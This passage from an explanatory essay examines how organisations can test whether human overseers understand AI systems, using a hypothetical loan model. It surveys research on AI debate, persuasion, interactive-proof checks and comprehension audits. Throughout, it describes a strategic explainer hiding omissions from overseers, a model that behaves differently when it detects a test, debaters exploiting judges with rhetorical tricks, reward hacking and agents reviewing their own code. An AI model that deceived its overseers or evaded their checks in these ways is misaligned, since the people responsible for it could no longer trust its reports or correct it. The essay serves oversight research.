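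An explainer can also influence which questions people ask by answering some at length and others briefly, or by suggesting what to look into next. Even a well-meant list of questions can have gaps. Mindlin and colleagues gave their participants seven kinds of question to choose from, but none let them ask whether the explanation left anything out.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested in *Confirmation bias* whether an AI's suggested questions help people check its answers. They paid 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers knew that the AI was usually but not always right. They spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to check its answer.

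The lists didn't help. Freelancers who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. The researchers had asked GPT-4 for helpful suggestions, so a strategic explainer would probably do more harm than these lists did.

### One application in 500

An examiner can avoid steering by drawing applications at random, but a rare rule may still escape him. The omitted rule affects 1 application in 500, so the chance that *n* random applications include at least one odd rejection is

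1 − (499/500)ⁿ

| Applications in the test | Chance of at least one odd rejection |
|---|---|
| 20 | 4% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 500 | 63% |
| 1,500 | 95% |

At a minute per question, a test with 1,500 applications would take the overseer 25 hours. Because 1 rejection in 100 is odd, a test that draws only rejections would need about 300 applications for a 95% chance of including an odd one. But a balanced test with ten approvals and ten rejections has only about a 10% chance of including one.

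Even if an odd rejection comes up, the score will hardly change. An overseer who gets only that question wrong scores 19 out of 20. In a test of 1,500 questions, she would meet about three odd rejections and still be right 99.8% of the time. The examiner would have to investigate why the model's output differed from her answer on the questions she got wrong, instead of dismissing a single mistake as a slip.

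This calculation also assumes that the model behaves in the test as it does in use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution during it. If the loan model applied its rule about gaps only to real applications, 1,500 specially prepared test cases would be no better than 20.

The examiner might even become more confident in the explanation. Suppose he runs a copy of application 4127 through the model to see what caused the rejection. If the model detects that the copy is a test and approves it, he may conclude that the original rejection was a clerical error. The log of real decisions would be better evidence, because the model made those decisions before he chose them for a test.

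### How people judge a confident AI

People could in principle protect themselves by noticing when an explanation is wrong. In an early experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 online workers check factual claims using either a search engine or an AI's explanations. Those with the explanations worked faster and were about as accurate overall, but they relied on the AI too much when its explanation was wrong. Showing workers both search results and explanations was no better than showing them search results alone.

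*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* gave people science problems they were unlikely to be able to solve, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. People accepted 57% of the answers when they saw no explanation, and 66% when they saw one arguing that the answer was right. Acceptance rose by about 14 percentage points for right answers and about four for wrong ones. With 25 people in each group, the four-point rise could easily be chance. The paper concludes that such explanations persuade without informing, but these figures suggest they helped people slightly in telling right answers from wrong ones.

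The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study became more confident in the AI's answer after looking things up, even when it was wrong. This happened even in a second wave of participants, who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest confirmation bias as an explanation, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The freelancers may have become more confident in the AI's conclusion whenever they confirmed a detail of its answer. The same could happen to the bank's overseer if she opened 100 random files. There is an 82% chance that every file would fit the explanation, and she would then feel surer that it was complete.

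In the other study in that paper, 192 people could question an AI about problems on which its initial answer was right 75% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, still below the AI's. In 72 cases, they got the right answer even though the AI's initial answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the AI supported the right answer when they asked about it. In 40 others, they caught the AI contradicting itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably not work against a competent deceiver, or against a model whose mistaken beliefs are consistent.

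The AI in these studies was not trying to persuade anyone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems that were. Researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute compared them with human persuaders in text conversations about British policy. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and prepared in advance. The debaters shifted people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI shifted it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

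The AI seemed to win by saying more. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When limited to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. People were poor at noticing inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. They were also as likely to feel that they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

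Hackenburg and colleagues mention AI auditors among the people a misaligned AI might influence. But their experiments tested opinions about policy, and an overseer can check at least some of what she hears against the model's decisions. The effects also faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. That fading would not help a bank much if the overseer approved the model on the day she heard the explanation.

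### An explainer that is only mistaken

One could reasonably object that none of this evidence shows an AI deliberately misleading its overseer, and that many explainers may be honest. The loan model's explainer might not know about the rule on gaps. In *Truth, Lies and Bullshit*, Caminada draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt to distinguish a liar, who knows that a statement is untrue, from a bullshitter, who lacks the knowledge to support it. A language model that fluently explains a decision without access to the reasons for it would be closer to a bullshitter. An explainer could also have good evidence and still be wrong.

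The overseer would be in much the same position with any of these explainers. She would believe income and debt explain everything, and a short random test would probably not show otherwise. If the examiner took his answer key from the explainer, he would mark her mistakes as correct whether the explainer had hidden the rule or never known about it. A bank therefore has reason to get its questions and answer key from another source, even if it is sure the explainer means well.

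Intent does affect where the mistakes are likely to be. If an honest explainer is wrong about many kinds of applicant, the examiner will happen to choose some of them, and more questions will uncover more mistakes. A strategic explainer has a reason to be accurate wherever it expects a question and to leave its omissions elsewhere, so a good score on the usual questions is weaker evidence of its accuracy on the rest. Once someone finds application 4127, it also has a reason to offer the overseer another excuse, whereas an honest explainer can help look for the cause.

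## Which safeguards hold up against a strategic explainer?

The simplest safeguard is to keep the explainer away from the test. If the examiner writes the questions himself, the explainer cannot leave out application 4127, and it can prepare the overseer only for questions it guesses in advance. But if the examiner learned about the model from the same explainer, he will mostly ask about income and debt, because nothing he knows suggests other questions.

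Drawing the answer key from the model's logged decisions stops the overseer from earning marks for repeating something false. But the bank has to record those decisions with software that the explainer cannot edit, or the explainer could change the key.

An examiner with an independent log can turn the explanation into an exact rule, have a computer apply it to all 10,000 logged applications, and list every decision the rule gets wrong. The list would include the 20 odd rejections, so nobody would need to spend 25 hours drawing files to find one. An explainer that expected this would have a reason to stay vague, since a computer cannot apply "the model weighs income against debt" without knowing the weights. The bank should therefore insist on an explanation precise enough for a computer to apply.

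Even then, the log contains only decisions, not the reasons for them. Suppose the explainer, faced with the list, adds that the model rejects forms with gaps. The new rule could fit all 10,000 decisions and still be false, because many different rules would fit the same twenty cases. Perhaps most of the people who leave the gap belong to one ethnic group, and the model is reacting to some other sign of their ethnicity. The log also can't be used to check the rule on kinds of applicants who have never applied.

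### One AI to question, or two that argue

An opposing AI could look for reasons the examiner hasn't thought of. Researchers compare two arrangements. In consultancy, one AI argues for an answer and a person questions the AI before deciding whether to believe it, much as the bank's overseer does with her explainer. In debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and the person judges between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AIs that know more than they do. Debate depends on it being harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

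Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, first tested this with people playing the AIs. The debaters, most of them from a university debate team, read a science-fiction story that the judge could not see. They then argued over which of two answers to a question about the story was right, and could show the judge short quotations that the software had verified. In consultancy, one debater argued alone for an answer that was wrong half the time. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, even though the debates were about a third shorter.

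In 52% of the consultancies that misled the judge, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, and a more skilful consultant would do this better. In 46% of the debates that went wrong, the honest debater had missed an argument or quotation that a more skilful debater would find. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the difference between debate and consultancy disappeared. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at deceiving or arguing.

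AI debaters did make a difference in a later experiment, reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The experiment used similar stories and questions, with both people and AIs as judges.

| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% right | 78% right | 88% right |
| AIs | 48% right | 54% right | 76% right |

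Khan and colleagues also made the AIs more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. AI judges became less accurate as the consultants grew more persuasive, but more accurate as the debaters did. A bank that expects its explainer to improve therefore has a good reason to prefer debate.

Consultancy may look worse in these experiments than it is in ordinary use, because the researchers made the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time. In the experiments by Recchia and colleagues, the AI chose which answer to argue for. This objection is fair if the explainer is usually honest. But a bank worried about a strategic explainer fears something close to an AI ordered to defend a wrong answer, so the harsher test suits this case.

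The judges in these experiments also could not read the story. Later work found a smaller advantage for debate when judges could read the text themselves, which suggests that the debaters helped mainly by bringing out evidence. That still helps the overseer, who lacks evidence. If an opposing AI searches the log and shows her application 4127, she needs no skill in argument to see that income and debt do not explain it.

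### Judges with opinions, and debaters with tricks

People rarely come to a debate without opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited judges with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and asked them whether claims about it were true. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies. Judges who began with the right answer abandoned it about half the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one. Among judges with mainstream views who stayed wrong, consultancy raised confidence more than debate did.

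*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), tested debates about little-known technologies in which neither debater had a hidden text to quote from. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, while consultancy made no significant difference. Debate helped these judges but did not make them reliable, since guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Accuracy reached 65.3% when the researchers combined the judgements of small groups and gave confident judges more weight. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

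AI judges gained less from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. A bank that wanted to replace its human judge with a cheaper AI would therefore have to test that particular AI first.

A debater can also win judges over with style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as padding its argument, adding jargon, slipping in a fallacy or planting an early impression. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent person. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that changed the verdict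 of at least one AI judge, so tricks chosen at random would probably have a smaller effect. But a strategic explainer could test its arguments on AI judges in the same way.

Whether an opposing AI helps seems to depend on whether it is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and whether the judge checks what it says. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI solved programming and logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker AI judge decided whether the solution was correct. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, and both conditions held in those three. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the disagreement instead of investigating it. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but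 it is still sensible for an overseer to open the file when the opposing AI cites application 4127. A single criticism also helped about as much as a longer exchange, so a bank might not need a full debate.

Opponents may also be useful while developers are still training an explainer. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provides the first evidence that AIs trained by debate are less likely to game their judge than AIs trained on an AI's ratings of their answers. They also mention an experiment in which debaters still learned to exploit the judge.

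### When neither side can find the flaw

A long argument is too much for a judge to check, so some forms of debate narrow it down. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that has written a large change to a program. A second AI says that one function returns the wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, the second disputes a step that relies on a code library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. A person can then settle the dispute by looking up which version is in use, without reading the rest of the code.

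This works only if the honest AI can locate the flaw. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater splits an easy question into parts so difficult that neither side can tell which part is wrong. For example, if a huge number is the product of two large primes, a computer can quickly establish that it is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to factor it. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater can show that the number is not prime, but has to pick a range that contains a factor. If only one range does, the chance of picking it is 1 in 10. The dishonest debater then splits the chosen range into ten again, and after six rounds the chance of having picked correctly every time is one in a million.

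The bank's explainer could similarly divide its claim about the model into thousands of claims about particular kinds of applicant. An opponent might be sure from the overall rejection rate that something was missing but still be unable to identify it.

Prover-estimator debate no longer requires the honest side to find the flaw. It works as follows:

1. The prover states its answer and splits the argument for it into a few smaller claims.
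2. The estimator says how likely each smaller claim is to be true.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities to dispute and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The prover splits the disputed claim again, and the process repeats.
5. In the last round, a person judges a claim small enough to check directly.

In each round, the prover gains points if it was right about the direction of the estimator's error and loses points if it was wrong. The number of points depends on the size of the error.

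The estimator can give each of the ten ranges a 90% chance of containing no factor, while maintaining that one of them does contain a factor and so the number is not prime. The prover has to dispute one of these figures, but it cannot find the range with the factor either. If it says that 90% is too low, it will be slightly right nine times out of ten and badly wrong once, so on average it gains nothing and hiding the flaw no longer helps it.

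Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a suitable argument can win no matter what the estimator does. They also prove that an estimator with computing power comparable to the prover's can stop a dishonest prover from gaining on average. But the estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of parts a claim is split into, so each claim must be split into only a few parts at a time.

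For an argument to be suitable, the prover must be able to answer every smaller claim correctly, and the argument must be stable. An argument is stable if small errors in the probabilities of its parts cannot greatly change its conclusion. For example, the claim that most studies find a drug effective is stable if two thirds of them do, since a sixth of all the studies could be flawed without changing the majority. A long mathematical proof is unstable because one wrong step can ruin it. If a prover has only unstable arguments for a true answer, the protocol rejects them as a precaution.

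The bank's question is near the unstable end because a single exception would refute the claim that income and debt account for every rejection. A cautious estimator could therefore defeat an honest explainer, even one that was right about every applicant. The weaker claim that income and debt account for most rejections would be easy to support.

The proofs also concern averages over many questions and the rewards that would train AIs to answer honestly. They do not guarantee the verdict in any one debate, and they assume the person's final judgement is correct. An earlier preprint's definition of stability caused an error in its main theorem, and three of the authors later found and fixed the error.

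### Checks that the explainer cannot steer

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) uses no opposing AI and sets no limit on how clever or dishonest the explainer can be. It builds on interactive proofs, a theory from the 1980s in which a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a much weaker verifier. The verifier doesn't have to follow the prover's reasoning, because it asks questions that are likely to expose a false claim however the prover answers. The paper replaces the classical verifier, a computer program that makes no errors, with a person who sometimes makes mistakes.

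Their example is an AI that has drawn up a conference timetable and claims it has no conflicts. Before the conversation starts, the organiser lists everything that must be true if the timetable has no conflicts, such as "Lee's two sessions do not overlap". She then picks an item at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If the check fails, she rejects the claim. If it passes, she has a little more evidence, and she accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold she set in advance.

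Suppose the list has 20 requirements, the timetable violates one of them, and the organiser makes no mistakes. Each random check then has a 19 in 20 chance of missing the violation. The chance of missing it 59 times in a row is (19/20)⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. After 59 passed checks, she can accept the timetable knowing that this procedure would approve a faulty one less than 5% of the time.

To allow for human error, Zhang and colleagues keep a running evidence value, *M*, which starts at 1. If the list has *J* requirements and the organiser carries out each check correctly with probability at least *c*, every passed check multiplies *M* by

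1 ÷ (1 − *c*/*J*)

She accepts when *M* reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest risk she will tolerate of accepting a false claim. For a 5% risk, the threshold is 20.

Their soundness theorem states that, if the claim is false, the chance of ever reaching the threshold is at most δ, whatever the AI says. This is because *M* then behaves like the money of a gambler who only plays games that are not in her favour. If she starts with £1, her chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20, however long she plays. Similarly, the AI can't raise its chance above δ by prolonging the conversation.

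By their completeness theorem, the probability that the organiser accepts a true claim is at least the probability that the AI answers every question adequately and she carries out every check correctly. If the AI always answers adequately and she is right on 99% of checks, this lower bound is 0.99 raised to the number of checks, or about 55% after 59 checks. At this accuracy, the rule requires 60 checks rather than 59, because a mistake could also let a conflict through.

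| Passed checks required | Highest chance of accepting a faulty timetable | Guaranteed chance of accepting a good one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 40 | 13% | 67% |
| 60 | 4.8% | 55% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

More checks protect the organiser from a dishonest AI but give her more chances to reject an honest one by mistake. To accept a good timetable 90% of the time after about 60 checks, she could make a mistake in only about one check in 560.

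She would do better to go through the list once, which takes 20 checks instead of 60. She would then accept a faulty timetable only if she made a mistake on the requirement it violates, which has at most a 1% chance, and she would accept a good one at least 82% of the time. Random draws are always less efficient when the list has a single violation, because reducing the chance of missing it to 5% takes about three times as many draws as the list has items. In Zhang and colleagues' own version, with 100 requirements and an organiser who is right 90% of the time, she would need 332 passed checks. They point out that if she made no mistakes, checking all 100 once would be enough.

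Random checks are much more useful when each one covers the whole claim. If an AI claims to have multiplied two large grids of numbers correctly, a method that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977 can check the answer using random numbers and far less arithmetic than the full multiplication. Each check catches a wrong answer at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues calculate that five checks would let a wrong answer through at most 3.3% of the time and accept a right one at least 91% of the time. Doing the whole multiplication in one go would let a wrong answer through up to 6.2% of the time, because a person is more likely to slip. The comparison uses assumed error rates, not measured ones.

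The number of checks the bank needs depends on how often the explanation fails. If it were wrong about one decision in ten, 29 flawless random checks would be enough. If it were wrong about one in 500, the bank would need about 1,500, and an examiner who is right 99% of the time would almost certainly make at least one mistake.

The explainer can also try to steer the examiner's questions. Zhang and colleagues let the organiser follow up anything suspicious, as long as she draws a fixed share of her checks at random. A follow-up can expose a conflict, but follow-ups that pass are left out of the calculation, since the AI may have led her to ask them. If only a fifth of her checks are random, she needs 1,663 passed checks instead of 332.

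Nobody has yet tried the method with people. Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which one AI answered difficult questions and another challenged it, but without the random checks or the threshold. On 198 science questions, the challenger accepted 7 of 47 wrong first answers unchanged, and 101 of 151 right ones. When the researchers told the answering AI to defend a wrong answer, it succeeded in 6% of conversations, or 9% when they also told it that the challenger was a smaller model. On a harder set of questions, with the same pair of AIs, the challenger accepted 32% of wrong answers and only 25% of right ones. These results show that an AI's acceptance of an answer after questioning can be very weak evidence that the answer is right, but they don't test the theorems.

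### Accepting a claim without understanding the system

These methods can justify accepting a claim even if the person who accepts it does not understand the system behind it. Zhang and colleagues call their goal "verifiability without transparency". After her checks, the conference organiser has good reason to believe that the timetable has no conflicts, but she may not know why the keynote is at ten o'clock or which session she could move if a speaker fell ill. The judge in the programming debate knows which version of the library is in use but not what the program does.

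There is a good case that a sound check is enough for oversight, even if the overseer doesn't understand the model. Her job is to approve what deserves approval, and the bank's overseer would still have got application 4127 wrong despite understanding her explanation perfectly. Her understanding made her confident but didn't protect her from error, whereas a sound check limits the risk of error whether she understands the model or not. It also works against an explainer that is far cleverer than she is. A model that combines thousands of inputs may be beyond anyone's understanding, and a bank that insisted on understanding it could then never approve it. People already accept many things on the basis of checks. Few drivers could explain how their brakes work, for example, but they can reasonably rely on an inspection.

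Verification might also bring some understanding. Carro and colleagues looked for signs of this by asking some judges a different question from the one debated. For example, after a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, they asked whether a crash in 2000 had involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Judges were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the debated question beforehand. The researchers suggest that the benefit carried over, but the result was not significantly better than guessing. A judge could also get the crash question right just by having learned that supersonic airliners existed, which would show little understanding.

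The first objection is that someone has to know which claim to check. In the debate experiments, the researchers supplied the question and two answers, one of which was true. The organiser knew what a conflict was and could list every way for one to arise. Nobody at the bank knows that gaps in the form matter, so nobody would think to ask the explainer to prove that they don't. The overseer could verify a hundred true claims about income and debt and still not find the one she needs. Zhang and colleagues add that checking a formal claim does not show that the claim captures what the person meant. Their guarantees also don't cover contested judgements or questions about how a program behaves on every possible input. Whether the model is fair is a contested judgement, and how it will treat next year's applicants is close to a question about every possible input.

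A verified claim also covers only the situation that someone checked. Suppose the bank has verified that income and debt explain all but 20 of last year's decisions, and then redesigns its application form. The new form leaves out a field on phones, so the model finds a gap in every phone application and rejects it. If a tenth of applicants use their phones, the model now rejects 28% of all applications instead of 20%. The claim about last year's decisions is still true, but it doesn't help the bank understand the new rejections.

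The bank could have set a limit in advance, such as stopping the model whenever rejections reach 30%. An overseer can apply that rule without understanding the model, but somebody has to choose the number, and in this case the rejection rate stays just below it. An overseer who has only the verified claim and the limit might well attribute the increase to poorer applicants. One who knows that gaps lead to rejection has a reason to look at the new form, and can stop the model before it turns away thousands of people who should have had a loan.

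Verification is enough for a single decision with a clear standard, such as whether a timetable has conflicts, and requiring the organiser to understand the system too would waste time. But the bank's overseer has authority over a system that will keep making decisions in conditions nobody has checked, and she has to notice when a new question needs asking. Verified claims can give her reliable facts to reason from and her examiner an answer key that the explainer did not write. Neither the debates nor the random checks test whether she can use those facts.

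## How would an organisation examine its overseers?

A bank with verified facts about its loan model still has to find out whether the overseer can use them. Somebody has to decide when to question her, who does it and what happens if she fails. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) contains the most detailed plan, written for the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say that AI already writes 75% or more of their new code. An engineer at such a company may direct hundreds of AI agents and approve work that nobody has read. One Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

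These engineers are overseers too. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors question them about a piece of work they approved. If the engineers cannot show that they understand it, the company may not release anything that depends on it.

### How a comprehension audit works

1. *Selection.* The auditors follow the company's work for months and pick a contribution, meaning a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a new training dataset or a finished experiment. They may pick it because it is important, because reviewers seem to have paid it little attention, or at random.
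2. *Preparation.* They read the code, the results and the records of past decisions, and draw up topics with possible follow-up questions. They may use AI to learn about the work, but they have to understand it well enough to run the meeting themselves. The people responsible don't yet know about the audit.
3. *Notice.* The auditors set a date too soon for anyone to make up for what they never understood. If the company misses the deadline, the work goes on hold until the meeting takes place.
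4. *Meeting.* For up to about 90 minutes, the contributors explain what they made, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse anything or write their answers.
5. *Grading.* The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. For each important question, at least one contributor must have an adequate answer. A single critical gap is enough for a fail.
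6. *Appeal.* The contributors can ask for corrections to a draft report and then appeal to a review board. The board relies mainly on the original meeting, so that an appeal does not buy time to study. Any restrictions stay in force in the meantime.
7. *Halt.* After a fail, the company pauses every release that depends on the work, including releases for internal use, until the contributors have closed the gap. A team that keeps failing loses its authority to release anything.

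The auditors can drop an audit during preparation if the records show that people understood the work or if the risk is low, unless they selected it at random to meet a quota. The process requires a lot of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) ranks audits from AAL-1, which gives limited assurance, to AAL-4, which gives very high assurance. From AAL-2 upwards, auditors spend months inside the company and can interview its staff. Bodkin and colleagues think AAL-2 would be enough.

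They illustrate the meeting with an invented team whose software tries out many versions of a model, scores them and automatically passes the best one on to other teams. AI wrote about 70% of the code. The team leader describes the design well and can justify the scoring formula. When an auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, the leader answers that the software leaves it out of the ranking. The auditor asks to see this in the code. A colleague opens it and finds that the software fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a run that crashed could come first. Nobody knows whether this has ever happened, and the team fails.

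The leader's early answers would have earned a pass, but the gap showed when the leader made a precise claim that the auditor could check on the spot against the code. The bank's examiner could do the same by asking the overseer what the model does with an incomplete form. If she says that it looks at income and debt as usual, he can ask her to find an example in the log.

### Cramming and rehearsed answers

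A team that knew the date and the topics could memorise answers, just as an overseer could memorise a table of 900 loan results. So the auditors prepare in secret, give little notice and ask follow-up questions that are not on any list. Contributors must say when an answer relies on something they learned after approving the work. The auditors compare the answers with documents from the time, and they also count it as evidence when documents they would expect to find are missing.

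The audit is meant to establish what people understood when they approved the work, which is the hardest part to check. A good answer sounds the same whether the speaker understood the code at the time or read it the night before the audit, so the auditors depend on old records and on honesty. Bodkin and colleagues try to encourage honesty by ruling out punishment of individuals, but a fail still stops the team's release, and few people would want to cause that.

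Cramming is less of a problem for a bank. Its overseer is responsible for the model every day, so if she studies hard before the examination and still understands the model a month later, the examination has helped her. The examiner could check this by questioning her again then, without notice.

### Which rules the meeting has

As an examination dialogue, the meeting has many of the parts that Prakken lists, though only in outline. It has fixed roles, a time limit and three possible grades. Contributors have to answer on the spot, and an evasive answer can earn a fail. The auditors repeat each answer back before they go on, so a contributor can correct a badly worded answer before it counts. The minutes then serve as a rough commitment store.

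The proposal has no effect rules, however. It does not specify what happens when a contributor withdraws an answer, or whether a mistake he corrects himself counts less against him than one the auditor exposes. It also has no rule for contributors who contradict each other. Since one adequate answer is enough, a team could pass a question that half its members get wrong. The auditors choose the questions, so two pairs of auditors could question the same people about the same work and reach different grades without breaking a rule.

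Letting the team answer collectively makes sense in a large research project, where nobody knows everything, but it would be a mistake at a bank whose overseer decides alone. If only a colleague in another department knows that gaps in the form lead to rejection, the overseer will still misjudge application 4127.

### How many audits are enough?

A company that produces thousands of contributions cannot audit them all. If a fraction *f* of them would fail and the auditors pick *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

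1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

This is the formula for finding an odd rejection in a random test, with contributions in place of applications.

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

At a 25% failure rate, 17 audits a quarter would almost certainly find at least one failure. Eight audits would have an 89.99% chance of finding one, just short of 90%, which is why the table has nine. A manageable number of audits can therefore detect the danger Bodkin and colleagues mainly have in mind, which is that people across the company have stopped understanding their work. The same number would be much less likely to detect the problem if it affected only a few teams.

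The formula assumes that the auditors recognise every failure they meet. If they recognise only half, then at a 25% failure rate they need 18 audits instead of 9 for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure, and 35 instead of 17 for a 99% chance. A run of passes also doesn't rule out a substantial failure rate. If 16% of all contributions would fail, 17 random audits would still all end in a pass about 5% of the time.

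A bank with a dozen overseers has no need to sample them. It can examine all twelve.

### Are people paying less attention?

When failures are rare, the auditors need warning signs to know where to look. Bodkin and colleagues looked for one in code review, in which programmers read and comment on a colleague's proposed change. They studied 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations with notable AI work, and compared early 2024 with the nine months up to June 2026.

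The median amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by 183%. People other than the author still reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI, much as before, but by June 2026 the number of comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of its early-2024 level for these changes, and to 36% for changes with traces of AI. Accounts that submit changes in bulk received the least attention, and at times people reviewed fewer than 30% of their changes.

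These figures are less alarming taken together. If there is nearly three times as much code and somewhat under half as many comments per line, reviewers are writing about as many comments as before, spread over more code. The match is only approximate because the two figures cover different groups of contributors. The researchers found traces of AI in only 17% of changes by the end, but many tools leave no trace, so AI must have written some of the changes they counted as human. Companies may also review their private code differently, and a reviewer can understand a change and have nothing to add. Bodkin and colleagues therefore treat a drop in comments as a reason to look closer, not as proof that understanding has fallen.

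Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, and people are poor judges of their own understanding. More worryingly, 47% said that their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those same agents wrote, which is close to letting an AI system that explains its work also set the test of whether its overseers understand it.

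### The part nobody has to understand

For the audit, contributors need a thorough understanding of the design, the code and the process they followed, and good familiarity with the findings and their analysis of them. They do not have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, or understand deep learning better than the industry generally does.

Bodkin and colleagues argue that it would be unreasonable to expect contributors to understand the most advanced models well, because nobody does. This is right as far as it goes. An examiner cannot mark an answer when no one knows the correct one, and a test that everybody fails would either stop all development or soon lose its authority.

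But suppose the developers of the loan model face such an audit. They can explain why they chose this kind of model, where the training data came from and how they measured accuracy. They know that the code marks an empty field as empty and passes it to the model. They don't know that the model has learned to reject forms with empty fields, but they would still pass, because the standard doesn't require them to know this. The audit might go differently if an auditor had found application 4127 in the test results, since contributors are supposed to know about recorded anomalies, though they don't have to explain them.

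"Why does the model behave like this?" can mean two things. It can mean how training produced the behaviour and which of the model's internal numbers are responsible, which often nobody can answer. It can also mean which facts about an application change the result, which the developers can answer just by filling in the empty field and running the application again. The state of the science justifies exempting them from the first question, but the exemption also covers the second.

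A narrower exemption would still excuse overseers from questions about the model's internal workings, but would add simulation questions about its behaviour. If an engineer has changed the training data so that a model admits more often that it doesn't know something, the auditors could ask her to predict its answers to ten new questions, then put those questions to the model. This would show whether she knows what her change did. But ten questions cover almost none of the text a language model can accept, and they would probably miss behaviour as rare as the odd rejections.

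Another problem with tying the standard to what the industry understands is that the standard drops if companies everywhere come to know less about their models.

### How much understanding is the minimum?

In *Position*, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) propose a Cognitive Integrity Threshold, the least that an overseer in a given role must understand to keep three abilities: checking more than whether an output sounds plausible, rebuilding the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and noticing when a case lies outside the system's limits and needs escalating. Being good at one does not make up for being bad at another. An overseer below the threshold can still approve outputs, which Lin and colleagues call empty oversight.

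They want organisations to test these abilities regularly and without AI help. A programmer might have to diagnose a bug the examiner has planted, and a doctor might have to spot an error planted in a patient's chart. A bank could reverse the decisions in five files, mix those files with 45 unaltered ones and ask the overseer to pick out the reversed decisions. She would find all five by applying the income-and-debt explanation. If application 4127 were among the other 45, she would pick that too, and the examiner would have to work out why a real decision looks like a planted mistake.

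Lin and colleagues argue that oversight collapses abruptly once understanding falls below a threshold, but they don't give a number for it. They support the claim with research on automation in general and do not measure such a collapse. The loan case doesn't obviously fit, because the overseer handles ordinary applications well and unusual ones badly, and she would get steadily worse if unusual ones became more common.

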